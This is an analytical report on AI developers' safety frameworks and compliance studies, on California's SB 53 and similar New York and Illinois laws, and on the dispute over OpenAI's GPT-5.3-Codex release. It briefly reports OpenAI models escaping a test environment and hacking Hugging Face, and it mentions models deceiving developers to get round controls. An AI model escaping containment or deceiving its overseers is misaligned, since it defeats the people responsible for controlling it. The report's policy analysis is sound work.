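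The standard is deliberately high. Aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their standards, often by learning from accidents, so low scores are not surprising in such a young field. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that SaferAI helped the third-placed company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

### Scores by company and by dimension

OpenAI scored 33 per cent, just behind Anthropic. The other ten companies were G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8).

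| Dimension | Highest | Lowest | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | Cohere, Microsoft and Naver, 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | Cohere, 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | xAI, 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | Cohere, 7% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows the best mark that any company received on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices, which are already in its competitors' written frameworks, would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median.

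The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy many practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, although banks have long had internal auditors. G42 promised a yearly external audit of its compliance. NVIDIA promised "regular safety drills", the closest match in the study to the rehearsals that the US Army recommends for its rules of engagement. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the combined score is only 39 per cent, possibly because nobody has good methods yet.

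Promises like these may be easier to make than to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in capability. Such companies may have good ideas, but they may also find strict promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to trigger them soon.

### Why vague commitments are hard to check

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. This is partly because the triggers are poorly defined. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

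The responses are often vague too. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. That may be a little harsh on xAI, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as basing its thresholds on scores in public tests. Most companies did fairly well at describing how they decide whether to release a model. But if a company will release a model once the risk is "acceptable", and has never said how much risk that is, knowing its procedure does not help much in predicting whether it will release the model.

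Some promises are worded so that a company could hardly break them. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave a dangerous system running and still comply. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so an evaluator who found a breach might not be free to describe it.

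### What a score for a document leaves out

A company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. The scoring also rewards a company for having a process, even a bad one. For example, a company earns marks for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

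The choice of evidence can change the ranking. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. They used the White House's wording to split the commitments into 30 parts, and gave a company a point for each part that material it had published by the end of 2024 showed it met. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the points, and the whole team settled the rest.

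The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI got 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. IBM got 53, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50. Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored between 37 and 47. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

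| Commitment | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 companies, 100% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | Anthropic, 100% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Google, 100% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 100% |
| Red-teaming (testing by people who act as attackers) | 35% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 100% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Six companies, 67% |
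| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, 100% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Disputed |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, which differ only because one set of figures gives Palantir zero for this commitment and the other gives it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Half the companies got full marks for labelling audio and image output because they made no audio or image models. All sixteen got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

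The wording of the commitments was also a problem. One part was simply to protect children, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They thought such commitments might be too vague to mean much, and recommended that future ones specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report on it.

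In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise expect companies to vary in how well they keep voluntary promises. They base this on a study of earlier commitments, and both Murray and a co-author of the White House study contributed to the report, so the report isn't really independent confirmation. They say so few people have checked compliance with the safety frameworks because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there were no standardised external audits.

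### Four kinds of clause

Some of the vagueness is easier to see in individual clauses. The table sorts examples into four types, drawing on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's August 2025 framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it. A prohibition bars an action, at least until a condition holds. A conditional duty requires an action if something happens. A permission leaves the choice to the company, and a statement of intent describes an aim or attitude.

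| Company | Clause | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It releases a model that has reached a threshold "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". | Prohibition |
| Google DeepMind | If a model reaches an alert threshold, "we will assess" how close it is to the main one. | Conditional duty |
| Google DeepMind | "[W]e may engage relevant external actors, including governments". | Permission |
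| Google DeepMind | "[W]e aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". | Statement of intent |
| Meta | Security measures "must be implemented before the model can be considered for deployment". | Prohibition |
| Meta | "We will update a preparedness report promptly" if a change materially alters the assessed risk. | Conditional duty |
| Meta | "Mitigations may be re-evaluated periodically". | Permission |
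| Meta | "We will aim to fully explain the scope and design goals" of its tests. | Statement of intent |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". | Permission |
| xAI | It "seriously considers safety and security" while developing models. | Statement of intent |

Some clauses are hard to sort. Meta also writes that if a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, the company would release or continue developing it "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Meta probably meant "only when", which would make the clause a prohibition, but the literal wording is closer to a prediction.

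Permissions are also common in rules of engagement, where they authorize actions that would otherwise be off limits. Under the Sanremo Handbook, a captain needs a rule allowing warning shots before using them to enforce sanctions. Google DeepMind can already consult a government without anyone's permission, so writing that it "may" do so has no effect.

The prohibitions are stronger but still depend on the company's own decisions. Google DeepMind does not name the "appropriate governance function" or say how much risk is acceptable. When it judges the risk of misuse, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This is reasonable in a single case, but if several companies reason this way, each can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. An outsider could prove a breach of this prohibition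 only by showing that no review had taken place.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Google DeepMind's clause on telling governments about dangerous models is a good candidate for rewriting. It applies if the company assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company then aims to share relevant information where this will make frontier AI safer. The clause sets no deadline and leaves "relevant" and "appropriate" undefined, like blanks marked "SPECIFY" in the Sanremo Handbook that nobody has filled in.

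A version that someone could catch the company breaking might read:

> If a model reaches an alert threshold in any test, Google DeepMind will send the results and a list of the current safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute within 72 hours. The threshold in force when the test began applies. Within 30 days, Google DeepMind will publish the dates of the test and the notice.

The alert threshold is slightly below the critical one, so the duty begins before anyone has to decide whether the public is in danger. The second sentence is there because Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to change an alert threshold after a model has reached it. Anyone could compare the two published dates, and the institute, a government body, would know whether the notice had arrived.

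The 72 hours and 30 days are illustrative. The new rule would produce some unnecessary notices, but sending one takes little effort and does not stop a release. The rule would not catch a company that hid the test altogether, which would require someone with access to the company's records or an employee who spoke up.

### Revisions before and after the studies

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were working. In February 2025 xAI committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "we may notify", which turned a conditional duty into a permission. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a threshold for AI research that gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In version 3.0 the comparison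 was only with "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so they could not tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more room.

Two revisions in April 2026 were mostly improvements. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added lower thresholds for models that could do significant but not severe harm, and recommended stronger security against thieves and insiders. It also listed its changes but explained little about them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, welcomes the update but calls the new governance section "thin". The section is a single paragraph and names no committee or officer.

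Meta changed more, and in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) it called its new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". The old threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could have argued that a model didn't meet it because some other tool would also enable the catastrophe. Under the new threshold, a substantial contribution is enough. Meta has also added loss of control to the risks it covers and promised a public report with each major release. It would probably score better on governance now, because it names a Director of Alignment and Risk who is responsible for the assessments. But it is unclear who makes the final decision on a release, because one passage lets either the director or the Chief AI Officer approve it and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

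### The companies' case for flexibility

Google DeepMind argues that the research is at an early stage and that it cannot always predict which safeguards a future model will need. It also says some safeguards would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science" and therefore keeps no fixed set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

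Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. If a framework is mainly a way for a company to learn how to manage risk, loose wording may be appropriate, and rigid commitments could even distort the company's assessments. They think the current frameworks are better suited to that kind of learning than to holding a company to account.

The argument is convincing for tests and safeguards. Anthropic's early tests stopped being informative within a few years, and a company that had bound itself to them would have gained little safety. The argument is much less convincing for procedure, because a company can name the people who decide and set a deadline for reporting without knowing what its next model will be able to do. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, named three internal councils that could review the company's decisions, though version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate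 governance function".

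## State laws that hold a developer to its own framework

In California, safety frameworks stopped being purely voluntary on 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. The largest developers must now publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty if they don't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But all three states let each company decide most of what it promises in its framework, so a company that promises less has fewer legal obligations.

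### Who has to comply

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

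Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a model when releasing it, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework, and only they face civil penalties. A smaller developer that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses of more than $1 billion. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

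### What a large developer must do

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to warn anyone beforehand, and the justification does not need anyone's approval.

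When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, along with the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot see these summaries. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is otherwise fairly favourable to the law, warns that they could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

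A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. An incident without injury counts if it causes damage on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

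The law also bars companies from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents when they report a breach or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

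### What a million dollars amounts to

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. The leading developers are far larger. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, an average of $50 billion each. For a company of that size, the maximum penalty is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue.

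It may be better to compare the maximum fine with the cost of obeying. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue delayed a model for a week to fix a safeguard, and the delay cost it 1 per cent of that week's revenue, it would lose about $9.6 million, more than nine times the maximum fine for one violation.

The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, because the law does not specify whether a company that ignores a safeguard for 100 days has committed one violation or 100. Even at the maximum penalty per violation, it would take 500 violations to reach 1 per cent of the larger company's revenue. European Union law, by contrast, ties its maximum fines to turnover.

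A lawsuit could also expose internal documents and worry customers and investors. A company selling shares to the public might care about that much more than the fine of about $1 million. But a lawsuit depends on an attorney general finding out about the breach and thinking the case is worth bringing.

### Why a vague framework is easier to obey

Suppose the same safeguard fails at two companies. One has promised in its framework to suspend the affected model within 24 hours. The other has written, as xAI did, that it "may" shut the system down. If both leave the model running, only the first has broken the law. A company can also write generous exceptions into its framework and still comply when it uses them.

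SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to make loose promises rather than strict ones. It is too early to know whether companies have responded by weakening their frameworks. In the first months after the law took effect, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly improved theirs, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in separate documents, so SB 53 may have had little to do with that decision.

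The statute limits the problem in several ways, none very strong. A company must address all ten topics, including thresholds and internal use, but it only has to describe its approach. A sentence saying that it judges each model case by case might be enough. A duty to justify changes could have made xAI and Google DeepMind explain their 2025 revisions, but would not have prevented them.

The ban on false statements is probably the most useful limit because it does not depend on how the framework is worded. Even if its framework is vague, a company breaks the law if it claims to have thoroughly tested whether a model could help with biological weapons when it knows it skipped the tests. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

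Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* suggests that customers and investors may come to expect risk assessments and transparency reports, which would give companies a reason to write good ones. Some developers had published very little, and Lawfare points out that the law makes them disclose what companies such as Anthropic already published voluntarily.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

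### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's October report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same ten topics. The table compares them using the statutes, including New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

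| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
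| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

Even the higher penalty for repeat violations, $3 million, is small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about half an hour. As in California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

New York's law does more to prevent vague frameworks. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas California asks only how the company "approaches" it. A very thin framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act. The office could presumably use that power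 to specify how much detail is enough.

The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 went much further than the final act. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes a requirement for "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, which the attorney general could have enforced. Under that standard, a company could have broken the law while following its own framework. The final act has no such rule. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that an audit requirement was also removed after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

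Illinois kept the audit requirement, under which a large developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and must report any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Even the attorney general seems to be entitled only to the redacted version, although another clause implies that the state may hold unredacted ones.

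Requiring an audit is a real improvement on waiting for a whistleblower. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who mostly checks whether the company has kept its own promises. An audit of a framework full of "may" and "aim to" will probably be quick and favourable. Legislators also delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, the Daily Herald reports, so there will be no results before then.

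The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all three states. This was partly intentional. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers were pursuing such a standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, since companies can follow one set of rules more easily than many.

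### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security standards throughout development. The month before, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

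The proposal would fill a gap in SB 53, under which a break-in during testing is not a reportable incident unless it injures someone, does catastrophic damage or involves a certain kind of deception. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. This advantage seems a minor concern while the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become more serious if California lowered that threshold.

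*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that if governments act early they may entrench bad rules, and if they act late they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and it produces evidence that legislators can use later. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

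The Carnegie writers treat SB 53 as a first step. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, and it needs more capacity to evaluate models. Deciding the level of detail will be hard because SB 53 does not appear to give any agency the power to set it. The writers know the subject well but are not entirely detached from it. One helped write the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

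Newsom's administration went further eight days later. Under the recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

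Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". California's own law also lets companies set their own standards. The recommendations would change that, but they are not yet law. In September, Newsom signed two related bills that set standards for organisations that verify AI systems and create a registry of auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that the state is still dealing with conflicts of interest among evaluators.

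### Federal proposals to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the frameworks would be voluntary again.

The Trump administration has been pushing to override state AI laws. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order and a March 2026 White House framework, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard in place of state rules. Two earlier attempts in Congress had failed. The administration mainly argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and be especially hard on start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. That is a fair worry about state AI laws in general, since Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted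 more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026, but it is a less convincing argument against three nearly identical laws whose main duties exempt start-ups.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a high bar, but none of the three state laws lets the government block a dangerous model at all. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

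In California and New York, a company may follow an approved federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole act, but only if the standard also required independent audits at least as strict as those in the act.

### Flexible and prescriptive rules

Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. Anthropic's experience supports him, since it redefined its threshold for automating AI research twice in 2026. Had an earlier definition been in a statute, only the legislature could have corrected it. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would have the same problem. Detailed rules can also require companies to publish more, and the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects that even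 the current reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

The case for prescriptive rules is that a company under commercial pressure should not set the standard by which the state judges it. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to evaluate it. Disclosure works reasonably well for investors, who can decline to buy the shares. But people who might die in an epidemic that a model helped cause have no similar choice, and may never have used the model.

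Legislators could set strict procedures for changing a framework and still let the developer choose its own tests. Officers in the US armed forces may tighten the rules of engagement they receive but may not loosen them. A state could adopt a milder version of this rule, under which a developer could tighten its framework at once but would have to publish any loosening, say, 60 days before it took effect. The old version would still apply to models already in testing. This rule would stop a developer from dropping a safeguard in the week when a new model failed to meet it.

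Companies might respond by promising less, since they could no longer weaken their commitments quickly. To prevent that, the state would also need to require some minimum content in each framework, such as a numerical threshold for each type of risk and a named person who decides on releases. Companies could still choose the thresholds, but only before seeing the results.

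## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, the company's main set of promises about dangerous models. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous clause. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and in November California sued OpenAI. The lawsuit also involves the Preparedness Framework.

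### How the Preparedness Framework works

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest, though OpenAI was preparing a new one in August 2026. OpenAI designed the framework to prevent "severe harm", meaning an outcome that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of AI capability and sets two thresholds for each.

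| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
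| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace for several months |

A High model needs strong security while OpenAI is developing it. In the first two areas, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, this promise could let OpenAI resume development once it has specified the safeguards, but another passage requires them to be in place during development.

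OpenAI also keeps a list of abilities it studies but does not yet track in the same way, often because it cannot measure them well. Both disputes involve one of these abilities, long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks they set in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent this and how well those measures work.

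In version 2, OpenAI also gave safety drills lower priority and put more effort into attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. This probably tests the safeguards better, but it gives staff less practice at responding when one fails.

### Who decides, and what a competitor can change

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

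OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI's clause is stricter in some ways than Anthropic's appendix on competitors, which usually leaves Anthropic free to continue when it knows little about its rivals. OpenAI has to know something about its rivals before it can relax any requirement, and outsiders would hear about the change. But being more protective than a careless competitor might still provide little protection. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in its reported answers to either dispute.

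### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed all three sets of cybersecurity tests. In one set, which simulates attacks on whole networks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

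To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required some users to prove their identity. It did less about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It monitored employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI admitted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

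The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group considered this a breach of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

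### Which reading the text supports

The disputed rule is in a table in the framework, where one column describes the risks of High cybersecurity capability and the next lists the safeguards.

| Column | What OpenAI wrote | If a High rating is enough | If autonomy is also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. | This explains one reason for the rule. | This limits when the rule applies. |
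| Safeguards | OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard, set out in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment". | OpenAI needs them for any High model that it uses widely inside the company. | OpenAI needs them only if the model can also act alone for long periods. |

OpenAI's reading has some support. The risk column describes two dangers: people using the model for attacks and the model escaping OpenAI's control. The safeguards column seems to address them in the same order. If the second danger arises only with long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy may not need the matching safeguard. OpenAI also calls the entries in the safeguards column "guidelines".

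But the requirement contains no such condition, and two other passages make OpenAI's reading harder to accept. The first, the entry for long-range autonomy in the list of abilities under study, calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High in *any* tracked area, whether or not the model is autonomous. This is not decisive, because the entry is under the heading "Potential response".

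The second is the appendix that the rule cites, which lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. That option would be almost useless on OpenAI's reading, because the rule would cover only models that can act autonomously for long periods. It makes much more sense if the rule covers every High model and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing a lack of autonomy.

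Overall, the text favours the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He was already a critic, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, also treated cybersecurity as a category that triggered these safeguards. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant, since people often write rules that do not match their intentions.

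On the more natural reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI's own reading allowed it to go ahead unless it had evidence of such autonomy.

The evidence on the model's long-range autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust tests for it, so the company relied on substitutes and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of a demanding set of multi-stage attack challenges, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

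OpenAI was also more cautious about the model's cybersecurity capability than about its long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it accepted the absence of evidence as sufficient. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that the model's growing abilities could reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

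### Interpreting one's own rule

A soldier or ship's captain who is unsure what a rule allows can ask a superior, and should not just choose the more convenient meaning. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and released the model. Its framework also gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Someone inside a company has to settle routine questions, but OpenAI's leadership appointed the people interpreting this rule and could overrule them.

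OpenAI deserves credit for pointing out the ambiguity in public. But it did so in the system card for the model that the clause affected, so outsiders had no chance to object first. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, which seems right and would not have been hard. OpenAI could also have followed the stricter reading until it had amended the text, much as commanders must obey a rule while they ask for a change. It promised to make future versions more explicit, but version 2 still has the old wording.

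No outside agency seems to have the power to settle such questions under SB 53, so a court would consider this one only if the attorney general sued. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a good reason to write them clearly, but no court has yet endorsed this approach.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, and there has been no ruling on the allegation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

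### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it, not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under SB 53. It serves the same purpose for European rules.

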